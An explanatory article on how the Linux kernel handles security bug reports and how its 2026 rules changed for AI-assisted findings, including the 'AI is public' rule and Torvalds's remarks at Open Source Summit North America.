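# Linux kernel rules for AI-assisted security reports, as presented at Open Source Summit North America 2026

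## How does the Linux kernel receive reports of security bugs?

In May 2026 the Linux kernel project changed its rules for security bugs found with the help of AI. Reporters must treat these bugs as public but withhold the code that triggers them. Developers give low priority to reports whose senders do not answer questions. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, presented the changes that month at Open Source Summit North America in Minneapolis.

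A kernel is the program at the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, divides memory and processor time among other programs, and stops one user from reading or altering another's data. Linux is the kernel on most servers and every Android phone, and a mistake in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Linux Kernel Security Demystified*, Kroah-Hartman (2023) counted 81,500 files and almost 37 million lines in version 6.5, of which any one system uses perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Greg Kroah-Hartman helps run the team that publishes updates to released Linux versions, and has worked on the kernel's security team since its creation in 2005.

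### How a change gets into the kernel

Nobody can oversee that much code alone, so the project divides it into subsystems such as networking and memory management. Most subsystems have a maintainer, a developer responsible for accepting changes to it. Many maintainers do this alongside a day job.

Anyone may propose a change by writing a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add, with a note (the commit message) explaining why. The author emails the patch to the subsystem's public mailing list, where other developers criticise it. If the maintainer accepts it, the patch goes into the maintainer's own copy of the source code and into linux-next, a combined snapshot of what developers expect the next version to contain. Only Torvalds can merge patches into the mainline, the official copy, but in practice he relies on the maintainers' judgement. Of more than 9,500 patches in one older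 version, 2.6.38, he picked 112 directly, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*.

A new kernel version comes out every two or three months. Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks, then publishes the first release candidate, a trial version for testing. Further candidates follow about once a week, and during that time developers should send only fixes. For example, "7.4-rc5" is the fifth trial version of Linux 7.4. After the final release, the "stable team" of Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin issues updates to it, accepting only fixes that Torvalds has already merged into the mainline. This order matters for security because the text of a fix is public before users of a finished version receive it.

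### The security list

Attackers can read public mailing lists too, so the project keeps a private one, security@kernel.org (the "security list"), for bugs that would let an attacker take over other people's machines.

The kernel's process for reporting security bugs began with a January 2005 post to the main kernel list, in which a user named Steve Bergman complained about missing instructions and asked how to report a possible vulnerability. Bergman wrote that some people seemed to think they should email Torvalds and, if he didn't answer quickly, release an exploit, which is code that uses a bug to gain something an attacker should not have. Two months later the developer Chris Wright sent Torvalds a patch that added a contact address and a 38-line document on security bugs. Kroah-Hartman's 2023 slides reproduce both emails.

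A handful of core developers from different major subsystems, all experienced with security bugs, read the list. They serve as individuals rather than as company representatives. LWN.net (2026), in *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*, reported that members may not tell even their employers about a matter on the list until the team has resolved it, and that this arrangement has let people living under different governments work together. If the team calls in a developer often enough, it subscribes them to the list to avoid the extra round of forwarding.

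Companies have often asked to join the team, or at least to receive early warnings. The team deliberately runs no early-warning list because, according to Kroah-Hartman, every such list leaks, so anything sent to one should be treated as public. The team stays small for the same reason.

A small team cannot repair 37 million lines of code by itself, however, so reporters write first to the maintainers of the affected code. Emily Shepherd criticised this arrangement in May 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, after the messy disclosure of Copy Fail, a kernel bug that let a local user gain higher privileges. Shepherd argued that most organisations share security reports strictly on a need-to-know basis, even among trusted colleagues, and that the security team should receive every report and bring in the right people itself. In *Precise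 disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) answered that the people who know the code have to write the fix in any case, and that forcing a tiny group to do all the work "does not scale". He also asked whether anything was leaking under the current process. Shepherd's message had not named any leak by a maintainer, so the kernel's practice looks fairly sound on the narrow point of secrecy.

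The list is only for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users of correctly configured systems, according to the Linux kernel documentation's reporting guide, *Security bugs*. A separate document, the threat model, sets out what the kernel does and does not protect against. Most reports sent to the list describe ordinary bugs that their finders mistook for security bugs, and AI tools greatly increased the number of reports during 2026.

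The team also does not publicise vulnerabilities or assign them CVEs, the public identifiers that companies use to track which known vulnerabilities they have to patch. A different group of volunteers assigns CVEs for the kernel, normally after a fix has reached a stable version. According to *CVEs* in the Linux kernel documentation, that group works independently of the reporting process and errs towards assigning a number, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. A kernel CVE is therefore poor evidence that anyone reported the bug to the security list.

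### One private report, from first email to released fix

Suppose that a researcher, reading the source of a network driver without any AI tool, notices a bug that lets any logged-in user overwrite the kernel's memory. Under the guide as of mid-2026, the researcher first checks that the bug is still there in a recent version, since many reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. The researcher then writes a reproducer, which is code or steps that trigger the bug, so that developers can confirm it and later test a fix. A reproducer may only crash the machine, while an exploit would go further and, for example, give the user an administrator's powers. The developers welcome working exploits in a private report, and promise not to release them without the reporter's consent unless they are already public.

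To find out whom to contact, the researcher runs a script, get_maintainer.pl, on the name of the faulty file. With the guide's recommended options, the script prints the maintainers' addresses and leaves out the mailing lists. Shepherd fairly complained that the guide's example didn't warn reporters that they might send confidential bug details to a public list if they dropped one of those options. Kroah-Hartman replied that the script itself documents the options.

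Reporters send the report to the maintainers as a plain-text email. Before May 2026, *Security bugs* required them to copy the security list every time. The May version still requires this when a message has two or fewer recipients. When a message goes to more maintainers, newcomers copy the list on their first few reports and can then stop, unless they need help. A reporter who cannot identify any maintainer writes to the security list alone.

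The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the report is valid, how urgent it is and who should handle it. If the email went to the wrong person, the security team forwards it. Willy Tarreau, a member of the team, wrote in a reader's comment on LWN.net that maintainers always answer forwarded reports quickly and give them top priority, even when the bug is minor (Tarreau, 2026, *Nice post!*). This is an insider's impression from the first days of January, before most of the events described in later sections.

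Writing the fix usually takes several exchanges. The maintainer may want the researcher to try another version or configuration, or to test a draft patch. The security team helps but does not always produce fixes on its own, as Tarreau (2026) noted in a change to the guide that April. In another patch from the same day, *Documentation: clarify the mandatory and desirable info for security reports*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that a significant part of the team's effort went into "begging reporters for patch proposals", or for patches in the normal format. Most reporters were willing but had not known that it would help.

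When the discussion is private at this stage, fewer people see the draft fix, and they test it on fewer machines. The kernel's developers acknowledge in their guide that closed discussions are less likely to produce the best fix, so they want most bugs, including many that have some bearing on security, on the public lists from the start.

Once the fix is ready, Torvalds merges it into the mainline and the stable team adds it to the versions that people run. The security team makes no announcement. According to Kroah-Hartman's slides, security fixes look like any other bug fix, and at least one goes in every week. The CVE team usually assigns a CVE about a month after the fix appears in a public release, unless somebody asks for one sooner. The emails on the security list stay confidential permanently.

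### Embargoes and the Linux distributions

Once a fix is finished, the people involved may agree to an embargo, a period during which they keep the bug and its fix secret. The kernel's developers prefer to publish immediately. In mid-2026 their rules allowed the reporter or an affected party to ask for a delay of up to 7 calendar days, or exceptionally 14 if everyone agreed that the bug was critical enough to need it. The only acceptable reason was to allow time for testing and for large-scale rollouts that have to be coordinated. On 1 December, Rudra (2026) still gave 7 days as the usual limit in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

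The days are counted from the start of the release process, when a robust fix exists, not from the first email. The rule sets no fixed limit on how long a bug may stay private while developers are still working on it.

Linux distributions, such as Debian and Red Hat, most often want a delay. They package the kernel with other software into a complete operating system. Many users get their kernel from a distribution, and building and testing a corrected one takes time. The distributions prepare fixes on their own private mailing list, linux-distros, before a vulnerability becomes public. Openwall, the security project that hosts the list, sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and prefers fewer than 7. When the embargo ends, the reporter must post the details to oss-security.

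On linux-distros, the embargo starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. If our researcher wrote to both lists on the same day and the fix took three weeks, the distributions' rules would require publication on day 14, a week before the fix was ready. Under the kernel's rules, the embargo would only begin on day 21 and could run to day 28, or in an exceptional case to day 35. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* therefore requires reporters of kernel bugs to notify the kernel's security team first and wait for the fix before writing to linux-distros. The kernel's guide gives much the same advice in capital letters.

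By then the fix may already be in a public repository, and Openwall would ordinarily consider the bug public at that point. It has made exceptions for kernel fixes that do not look like security fixes, so distributions can sometimes still get a few days' private notice.

The kernel's current limits accommodate the distributions' customs. The developer who raised them to 7 and 14 days explained in a Linux kernel commit message that some people had been leaving the mainline without a fix for long periods, and that kernel developers who learned of a bug through their jobs could be forbidden to report it. The longer maximum, which matches that of linux-distros, was meant to persuade those people to come to the security team early.

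Relations have nevertheless stayed cool. Shepherd objected that the guide's warning about linux-distros was off-putting. Kroah-Hartman replied that it was meant to be, because contacting that list caused more problems than it was worth. Shepherd also thought an outside reporter should not be left to decide whether and when the distributions hear of a bug. Kroah-Hartman answered that reporters need not coordinate anything if they do not want to. That is true, but the security team does not coordinate either, so a distribution may get no warning.

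### Rules that change by patch

The reporting guide is a text file, security-bugs.rst, in the same source tree as the kernel's code. Developers change it the way they change the code, by emailing a patch to a public list and waiting for a maintainer to accept it. Every revision therefore has an author and a date, and usually a public discussion. The Linux kernel change log for the file even has an entry, dated 4 April 2026, for Tarreau's correction of two typing errors.

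Tarreau also wrote the May changes. On 9 May he posted the third draft of a three-patch series, *Documentation: security-bugs: new updates covering triage and AI* (2026), which he described as an attempt to put recent discussions on the security list into writing. Other developers commented publicly and suggested changes. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the series three days later. He planned to leave it in linux-next for a short while and then send it to Linus Torvalds (Corbet, 2026).

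Tarreau disliked how the text spread the choice between a public and a private report over several sections, and said he would probably propose a rearrangement later. In November 2026 Torvalds merged a larger revision by Tarreau, in time for 7.4-rc5. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the revision brought together instructions that earlier edits had left inconsistent, and again changed the rule for when to copy the security list. Reporters should now copy the list on a first report, on a report they have had to revise, and whenever two or fewer maintainers are receiving the report.

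## Why did AI-assisted reports overload the security list?

Tarreau and his colleagues revised the guide so often in 2026 because the private list was receiving many more reports. Around 2024 it received two or three a week. Over the following year or so the rate rose to about ten a week, and from the start of 2026 it was five to ten a day, with the most on Tuesdays and Fridays. Tarreau gave these figures in a comment on the Linux news site LWN.net, which Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted on 3 April. Tarreau wrote the comment no later than 31 March, when another reader replied to it in *Significant raise of reports* (rgmoore, 2026).

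Tarreau is well placed to know because he reads the list as a member of the security team. But his figures are estimates ("maybe two years ago", "probably 10 a week"), and outsiders cannot check them because the list's archive is private. If the daily figure holds for all seven days, the list was getting 35 to 70 reports a week, at least eleven times as many as two years earlier.

The public count of kernel vulnerabilities per release rose at about the same time. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) describes a chart of these counts that Kroah-Hartman showed. The number was around 500 for version 6.9, dipped slightly for 6.14, and jumped to roughly 1,200 for 7.0, the version in final testing when Tarreau wrote his comment. The chart counts vulnerabilities rather than emails to the security list, so it cannot confirm his estimates, but it makes a sharp rise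 in early 2026 more plausible.

### From worthless reports to correct ones

Tarreau attributed the entire earlier rise, from two or three reports a week to about ten, to "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Kroah-Hartman gave a much lower figure at some point in 2025. In a remark quoted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), he joked that it had been zero days since the last "AI-hallucinated" security report, and said the average was about one a week, "not bad overall" compared with other projects. The two men may have been counting different things. Kroah-Hartman seems to have meant reports of nonexistent bugs at one moment in the year, while Tarreau was averaging a longer period from memory and may have included anything that a chatbot had padded out. The size of the 2025 problem is therefore uncertain.

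Tarreau complained publicly about the format and quality of these reports. In late November 2025 he proposed a change to the guide that discouraged reports in Markdown, which chatbots use by default and which marks formatting with asterisks and other symbols. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, objected that Markdown was perfectly readable and that the real nuisance was binary formats such as PDF and ZIP. Tarreau answered that the latest reports had so many asterisks that he could hardly find the relevant information, and that AI tools had written close to 100 percent of them. He could not remember one in this style that was both valid and ready to act on. He forwarded them to maintainers anyway, in case one contained a real bug, and wrote that he was "really ashamed" to do it.

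Developers were already spending time on bad reports before the surge in 2026. On 20 December, a user sent the security list links to three entries in the kernel's bug tracker and asked whether anyone could check them. In *A couple of security issues?*, Kroah-Hartman (2025) told the user to report them as normal bugs to the right maintainers. He added that they looked AI-generated, so "they could be a lie".

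A few months later he had changed his mind about the quality of the reports. In an interview in late March 2026, he said that "the world switched" about a month earlier and that developers were now getting real reports. He could not explain the change. Tarreau also said that month that most of the reports were now correct, and that the team had to bring in more maintainers to help with them.

Tarreau dates the jump in volume to the beginning of the year, while Kroah-Hartman dates the improvement in quality to about late February, so the volume may have risen first. On 2 January Tarreau was so pleased with the kernel's process that he said he had roughly copied it for HAProxy, the load balancer he created. By 2 April he described most of the team's work as unneeded overhead.

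Better tools made bugs cheap to find, even for people who knew little about the kernel. Kroah-Hartman's slides from later in 2026, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, show the whole method as one command. The user tells a language model that it is playing in a hacking contest, and asks it to find a vulnerability and write the most serious one to a file. The slides also cite an unnamed source who ran 11 sessions in parallel for three days on 200 targets, spent $10,000 on the models, and got 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 each. An anonymous case is weak evidence for the exact price, and the slides don't identify the targets as parts of the kernel. But if the true cost is anywhere near this, many people can afford to send the kernel a plausible report.

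As the reports improved, they created more work for the developers, who have to fix the bug and test the fix when a report is correct but can close a false report as soon as somebody sees that it is false. Somebody also still had to check each report, because the best models were wrong a quarter of the time, according to Kroah-Hartman's slides.

Tarreau hoped that the surge in reports would be temporary. He suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were introducing them, in which case the project was working through a long backlog. rgmoore replied that developers would have to examine new code just as closely before merging it, or new bugs would keep adding to the backlog. Neither had data on how many bugs were left.

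### Where the time went

In the notes to a patch of 2 April, Tarreau wrote that 80 percent of the team's work was identifying the affected subsystem in a report, looking up its maintainers, forwarding the report to them, and answering the reporter with the maintainers copied in. He called this a "huge and unneeded overhead", because reporters could have looked up the maintainers themselves.

As a made-up example, suppose a team member needs 15 minutes to read a report and another 15 to find the maintainers, forward it and reply. At the 2024 rate of two or three reports a week, this takes 60 to 90 minutes a week. At five to ten reports a day, it takes two and a half to five hours every day, including weekends, before anyone starts on a fix. Reading a complicated report carefully could easily take longer than 15 minutes.

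Some of this effort was unavoidable because it went to reports of real, serious bugs. Much of the rest went to duplicates, reports of ordinary or already fixed bugs, and reports that were too long or too speculative. A single report could have several of these faults.

Tarreau wrote in March that the team was seeing **duplicate reports** every day, with two people finding the same bug using the same or slightly different tools, which had "never happened before". In the first week of May, the team still received about one duplicate a day, and some bugs were reported three times, Tarreau told another developer on 8 May. The two reports may describe the bug in different words or start from different symptoms, so somebody has to read both closely enough to see that they match. Somebody must then tell the second reporter and perhaps deal with two competing fixes.

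The privacy of the list makes this worse. Before reporting a bug on a public list, people can search the archive and see that someone else got there first. On the security list, reporters cannot see one another's findings, as CybersecAsia's *Linux security list being overwhelmed by duplicate AI bug reports* points out. A conscientious reporter who looks for earlier reports finds nothing and sends the email. This can go on for as long as the bug stays private, so a slow fix leaves more time for duplicates to arrive. The team could not publish an index of open reports either, because the index would tell attackers where to look. (Duplicates are also evidence that a bug is not much of a secret, which became an argument for handling such bugs in public.)

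**Bugs that were already fixed** made up a significant part of the reports, Tarreau said, usually because someone had run a tool on an old copy of the kernel. A developer then has to recognise the bug, find the change that fixed it, and point the reporter to it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, maintainers were directing people to fixes that had gone in weeks earlier. Privacy contributes less to this problem because the fixes are public, though a reporter may not recognise the right one.

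**Ordinary bugs sent as security bugs** outnumbered the real ones. In the notes to a patch of 26 April, Tarreau partly blamed people pointing automated tools at random parts of the kernel. For example, a tool may correctly find that a command crashes the machine, but an attacker gains nothing if only an administrator, who already controls the machine, can run it. The team has to work out who can trigger the bug and what they gain by it, which may take longer than reading the report. The reporter then gets an email asking them to start again on a public list, after the bug has already waited in a private queue.

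**Long or speculative texts** slow down all of this, even when the bug is real. Tarreau, who compared reading the list to "taking a shower under the niagara falls", described AI-generated reports so long that the affected file, the version and the impact were hard to find. Many also listed theoretical consequences that the tool had invented. The reader has to work out which claims the reporter tested, and a reporter who has not checked the text cannot help. By May the team sometimes sent a report back with a request to shorten it.

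He also wrote that maintainers sometimes had to ignore reports that were too poor. This saves time, but a real bug in a badly written report may then go unfixed until somebody else finds it.

Forwarding a report leaves the remaining work to a maintainer, so hiring more people to forward email would not have helped maintainers much. Some subsystems got far more of this work than others. In the abstract of his July keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) told networking developers that their subsystem was "taking the brunt of the abuse".

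### The patches of 2 April

The team's first response was to ask reporters to do more of the work. On the morning of 2 April, Tarreau sent the security list three patches to the reporting guide, and that evening he posted them publicly. He wrote in the covering message that they covered the difficulties "we've faced this week". He wanted the public page updated as soon as possible so the team could answer an incomplete report by pointing to the rules. The next morning he sent a second version with small corrections to the links. Kroah-Hartman replied in under five hours that he had accepted it, and promised to get it to Torvalds in time for the final release of 7.0.

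The smallest patch asked people to write from a working email address. Another listed what every report must contain:

- the range of affected kernel versions, without which the team would not process the report
- a description of the problem, with traces that show it happening
- a reproducer, as source code or steps rather than a finished program
- any special conditions, such as settings or permissions, that the bug depends on

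Tarreau also asked for the suspected location of the bug, a tested fix, and any way for users to protect themselves in the meantime, but these were optional. The version requirement was aimed at reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. Tarreau required a reproducer on the reasoning that if nobody could reproduce an issue, nobody could exploit it, so it was not a security bug. That reasoning is flawed, since an attacker may succeed where a reporter failed, but the requirement makes more sense as a rule for an overloaded team because it puts the burden of proof on the sender.

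The remaining patch added instructions for finding maintainers with get_maintainer.pl. People reporting unrelated bugs had to send a separate message for each, so that one maintainer did not have to wait for another. Tarreau hoped the team would no longer have to look up addresses for 90 percent of reports.

If this had worked perfectly, the team in the example above would have saved the 15 minutes of forwarding on nine reports out of ten, but it would still have spent 15 minutes reading every report. The daily total would have fallen from 150–300 minutes to about 80–165 minutes, which is still more time each day than the whole task took in a week in 2024.

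The patches also did not address some causes of the overload. A reporter could meet every requirement and still send a duplicate, because the list was still private. The new text did not define a security bug, so a reporter could carefully document an ordinary bug and still believe it qualified. It also did not limit the length of a report, and the longer list of required information may have encouraged some tools to write more.

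By 26 April Tarreau was proposing further changes. In the notes to the new patches, he wrote that the security team was still handling "way more messages than really needed" and did not need to be involved every time, since most subsystems dealt with reports well by themselves. He also proposed a definition of a security bug and separate instructions for AI-assisted reports. These patches were the first draft of the series that Corbet accepted in May.

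The April rules had only twenty-four days to take effect, and many reporters had probably never seen them. In December, Kroah-Hartman had said of the plain-text rule that evidently not many people read the file. Tarreau was more hopeful by 8 May, when he noticed that AI tools seemed to be reading the guide for their users and expected their reports to become less painful for maintainers. But the duplicates kept coming, and on 17 May Torvalds still called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a post reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026).

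## What did Torvalds announce in Minneapolis, and what had already been decided?

Torvalds announced very little in Minneapolis. When he went on stage on 20 May 2026, the new rules were already in the kernel's source tree and on its website. His main contribution to them was an email he had sent on 6 May.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April | Tarreau posts the first draft |
| 3 May | Tarreau posts the second draft |
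| 6 May | Torvalds proposes that security bugs found by AI be public |
| 8 May | Kroah-Hartman agrees, and Tarreau writes the paragraph |
| 9 May | Tarreau posts the third draft, the first to include the rule |
| 12 May | Corbet accepts the series |
| 15 May | Corbet asks Torvalds to merge it |
| 17 May | Torvalds describes the rules in his Linux 7.1-rc4 post |
| 20 May | Torvalds talks with Dirk Hohndel in Minneapolis |

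### The first two drafts

The first draft had three patches, which covered copying the security list, the definition of a security bug, and AI-assisted reports. In the cover letter, Tarreau called the text "perfectible" and proposed continuing in small steps and observing the effects.

The patch on copying the security list was originally stricter than the rule the project adopted. Tarreau first wrote that reporters could copy the list if their message had two or fewer recipients, "and only in this case". Everyone else was to leave the list out unless they needed specific help. After comments from Kroah-Hartman, the second draft replaced this with the final rule, under which newcomers copy the list too. The final rule saves less email than the first draft would have, but newcomers are the people most likely to write to the wrong address.

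The definition of a security bug started as one long paragraph in the reporting guide. Much of it came from a proposal by Leon Romanovsky, another kernel developer, whom Tarreau offered credit as a co-author. At Kroah-Hartman's suggestion, the second draft moved the details into a separate 231-line file, the threat model. Tarreau explained that developers could then add rules for particular subsystems without editing the reporting guide.

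Under the patch, AI-assisted reports were to be short, factual and in plain text, with a tested reproducer and a tested fix. Kroah-Hartman had approved the patch by the time Tarreau sent the second draft.

Neither draft said that a bug found with AI was public. The guide already allowed reporters to use a public list for a bug that was trivial to discover, such as one that anybody could find with a widely available scanning tool. The first draft also sent "clearly trivial and publicly discoverable" issues directly to the public lists. Reporters using AI tools could have applied either passage to their own findings, but few did. Tarreau remarked on 6 May that most reporters thought they had done something exceptional, so a rule that let them judge their own findings would not move many reports off the private list.

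### How "AI is public" entered the third draft

That remark was part of an answer to Torvalds, who had just replied to the second draft. Torvalds liked the definition of a security bug but also wanted a rule that any security bug found by AI is public, because other people with the same ordinary tools could find it too. Tarreau answered about 15 minutes later. He agreed almost entirely but wanted an exception for the rare reporter whose own skill had led the tool to the bug, though he admitted he did not know how to phrase one.

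Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, suggested a different dividing line the next morning in the thread under Tarreau's patch. He proposed that a reproducer that crashes the machine could be public, but that anyone who had built a full exploit should write to the security list. Torvalds replied that this "would be a good rule", because it was explicit and did not depend on how important reporters thought their bugs were. Tarreau was more concerned about maintainers who had never received a security report and could be intimidated by a long one written by a language model.

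On 8 May Kroah-Hartman wrote that he was going to "violently agree" with Torvalds, although he did not want full reproducers in public. About an hour later Tarreau posted a new seven-line paragraph. Under this wording, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public" but should not share a reproducer publicly, since that could cause unintended harm. They should only mention that they have one, and maintainers may ask for it privately. Kroah-Hartman approved the wording in a short reply (greg k-h, 2026).

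The third draft followed the next day, with the paragraph unchanged. In the list of changes, Tarreau credited the idea with the note "AI is public, from Linus and Greg". The series now added 340 lines to the documentation, most of them in the threat model. The rule that drew the most attention made up about 2 percent of the new text and had first been proposed in public three days earlier.

The final wording differs from what each participant had suggested. Tarreau's exception shrank to half a sentence. Reporters may have valid reasons to think a bug is not public, but they must still treat it as if it were. The guide omits Zijlstra's distinction, under which he and Torvalds would have allowed a crash reproducer on a public list. It keeps every reproducer for an AI-found bug off public lists, which is more cautious than the rule Torvalds had endorsed a day earlier.

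The speed of the drafting also left a gap. In an email on 8 May, Tarreau had written that bugs found with AI should go to the maintainers and the public lists, and "never security@". The third draft's rule on copying the security list leaves this out. It requires a copy whenever a message has two or fewer recipients, with no exception for AI. A reporter who had found a bug with AI and had only one maintainer to write to could reasonably have copied the private security list as well. Tarreau seems to have known that this part was untidy, since he was already planning to rearrange it when Corbet accepted the series.

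### From accepted patch to release candidate

New documents would normally have had to wait for the next kernel version, because the period for adding new material to 7.1 had ended when Torvalds published its first release candidate on 26 April, the day of Tarreau's first draft. Corbet sent the series as a documentation fix anyway. In his request to Torvalds on Friday 15 May, *Updating the security-bugs document*, Corbet (2026) explained that he wanted to publish the text quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it. Version 7.1 was not due until June, so waiting for the next version would have delayed the text by at least several weeks.

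The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'* lists five patches. Three are Tarreau's, one adds a link to the threat model, and one corrects its description of an administrator's powers. Torvalds merged them almost at once. On 16 May, four days before the session in Minneapolis, Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* relayed a report by Phoronix, a Linux news site. It said the 7.1 kernel had added the new documentation, including the rule about treating AI-assisted findings as public.

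Torvalds drew attention to the rules on Sunday 17 May, in his post announcing 7.1-rc4. He mostly uses these weekly posts to list which parts of the kernel have changed, but in this one he also singled out the documentation. After describing the state of the security list, he wrote that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them in private wasted everybody's time.

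In the same post, which GamingOnLinux reproduced, Torvalds told reporters that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else had probably found it too. He said that people who wanted to be useful should read the documentation, write a patch, and add something of their own to what the tool had done. He asked them not to be the "drive-by" kind of person who sends "a random report with no real understanding", and conceded that the documentation "may be a bit less blunt than I am". By 18 May the new text was also on kernel.org.

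Of Torvalds's statements, this post comes closest to being the announcement. He wrote it within about two days of merging the rules and pointed readers to them, and news sites covered it.

Some of that coverage was a little inaccurate. Tom's Hardware correctly called the documentation newly merged, but said that AI-found vulnerabilities go directly to the maintainers and not through the private list. Tarreau had proposed this in his email, but the guide was less clear in May. The article also said that reports must include a verified reproducer. The guide does ask reporters to have their tool produce one and to test it, but it forbids attaching the reproducer to a public email, which a reader who followed only the article might have done.

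### The conversation with Dirk Hohndel

Dirk Hohndel interviewed Linus Torvalds on Wednesday 20 May, the last day of the three-day summit, according to the schedule of Open Source Summit North America (2026) and Brockmeier (2026), in *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*. The session was scheduled for 9:05 to 9:35 a.m. Hohndel runs a consulting firm and used to head the open-source office at VMware, a software company. Torvalds does not enjoy giving talks but agrees to be interviewed, and Brockmeier counted this as their 30th such conversation. The security rules were one of several subjects they covered in the half hour, along with 3D printing, guitar pedals and the recent 7.1-rc4 release.

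Torvalds said that when people find a bug with AI, their first reaction is sometimes to send it to the security list, because it may have security implications. As a result, duplicates overwhelmed the small group that reads the list. He advised that anyone who finds a bug with AI "should basically consider it to be public". His "should" is gentler than the guide's "must", although three days earlier he had described himself as blunter than the guide.

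He was harsher about people who publicise serious flaws before developers can act. A company can get attention in the trade press by being first to reveal a flaw in Linux, and Torvalds told the audience, "Don't be that guy." In two recent cases, the kernel's developers had learned of a security bug at the same time as the public, including attackers. He said that when this happens, developers have no chance to prepare a fix or help the people who run the code.

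Torvalds also discussed kernel contributions in general, saying that AI had hardly affected the project until about six months earlier. Late in 2025, the developers noticed an increase of about 20 percent in commits, which are individual changes to the code. He first assumed that people wanted their work in version 7.0, but later decided that AI tools had become good enough for many people to use. Many of the submissions were solid.

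The 20 percent figure measures changes to the code, not the number of security reports. Tarreau's estimates for the security list imply that reports rose at least elevenfold in two years. Even if he was off by a factor of two or three, private reports increased far more than ordinary development did. Torvalds's explanation for the 20 percent is also partly a guess. His first theory, that a round version number attracted contributors, may explain some of the increase, and he did not say how many of the extra commits involved AI.

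Torvalds was optimistic on the whole. He described a "love-hate relationship" with AI. He liked the technology but disliked the pain it caused, much of it social, because the tools force people to change how they work. He expected that pain to be temporary and the benefit to last. "I think finding bugs is great," he said, because the real problem is the bugs nobody has found.

Torvalds did not say that the security list would recover by any particular date, so it would be misleading to read this as a prediction about the list. The benefit also depends on maintainers fixing bugs promptly, because Linux may become less safe if many people can find a bug that nobody has time to fix. Torvalds acknowledged part of this problem when he warned that maintainers could burn out if the project managed the influx badly.

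Torvalds compared AI to the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the machine. Compilers also made programmers many times more productive without making them unnecessary. He said he gets angry when people boast that AI writes 99 percent of their code, since compilers write 100 percent of it. Serious software also needs decades of maintenance, which takes much more than writing prompts.

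Other developers at the summit had this problem too. Madelyn Olson and Jacob Murphy, who work on the Valkey database, were due to speak five minutes after Torvalds finished, about how maintainers could cope with an "AI flood". According to their abstract in the summit schedule, they would argue that maintainers can now reasonably demand exhaustive tests from contributors, because AI can help produce them within minutes. Tarreau makes much the same assumption in his text, where he asks for a tested reproducer and a tested fix.

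### Where the stage remarks go beyond the May text

One press account of the session says Torvalds announced new guidelines, while another says the project had just updated them. The dates confirm the second account. The summit publicised the rules but did not change them, though someone hearing about them there for the first time could easily have thought they were new.

Torvalds said that the project gives low priority to obvious drive-by reports, whose senders will not even answer questions, but the May text of the guide has no such priority level. It does say that developers may abandon a report if the reporter does not respond promptly or cannot discuss the findings effectively, and communication does not quickly improve. That sentence was already in the guide when Tarreau posted his first draft, and it applies to all reporters, whether or not they used AI. Tarreau's new section adds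 that an AI-assisted report risks being ignored if it does not follow the section's advice on length, format and testing. Torvalds was therefore describing how developers work in practice, which sounds slightly milder than the written warning because a low-priority report may still get an answer eventually.

He also said that the project had tools to sort incoming reports and push the drive-by ones down the queue. The May text includes advice for reporters about their own AI tools, but does not describe any tool that the developers use for sorting. The one tool he is known to have named, Sashiko, reviews patches that people post to the mailing lists and generates questions about possible mistakes. Torvalds said that its reviews were sometimes not great but that it quite often found real issues. Its reviews may save maintainers time when a report comes with a fix, but they are not evidence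 that software was triaging the private reports.

### A public bug with a private exploit

Torvalds told the audience to consider an AI-found bug public, and also to avoid publishing serious flaws before the developers have had a chance to fix them. These instructions seem to conflict, but the written rules remove most of the conflict by separating the bug from the code that exploits it. Reporters may describe an AI-found bug on a public list, where others can see that someone has already reported it. They must keep the exploit and any simpler reproducer private, and give them to a maintainer who asks.

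The instructions also apply to different bugs. Under the May rules, a researcher who finds a serious flaw without AI should still report it privately. Publishing such a flaw early does the most damage, because attackers may have no other way to learn of it. The developers assume that other people already know about a bug found with AI, or soon will.

Some of the conflict remains. Torvalds complained that developers had twice learned of a bug at the same time as attackers, and a public report of an AI-found bug also reaches both groups at once. Withholding the reproducer makes attackers do some more work before they can use the bug. The protection depends on how long that work takes, and Tarreau had pointed out on 8 May that the tools that find bugs are often good at writing reproducers too.

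## Which reports does the security list still want, and in what form?

The security list is only for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, pose an imminent threat to many users, and give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. Tarreau added these criteria to the reporting guide in May 2026, and the November rewrite kept them, as Pogorelec reported.

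### The test for the private list

A bug has to meet all of these conditions, and the guide does not define any of them precisely. "Urgent" probably means attackers could do harm before a fix arrived through the normal public process.

A "capability" here is something an attacker can do, such as read another user's email or take control of the machine. The bug must give the attacker a capability they did not already have. A bug that only lets users crash their own programs gives them nothing new, because they could already close those programs.

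A production system is a machine people use for real work, rather than for developing or testing the kernel. "Correctly configured" excludes bugs that appear only after an administrator has turned off a protection or given ordinary users access to something dangerous.

To qualify for the security list, a bug must be easy to exploit. One that works once in a billion attempts may be real, but it doesn't need an emergency channel. The bug must also affect many users. A flaw in the driver for a network card that almost nobody still owns doesn't qualify, however much power it gives an attacker.

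The guide advises considering whether a bug crosses a "trust boundary" before reporting it. A trust boundary is a line between parties with different rights, such as the one between ordinary users and the administrator or between one user and another.

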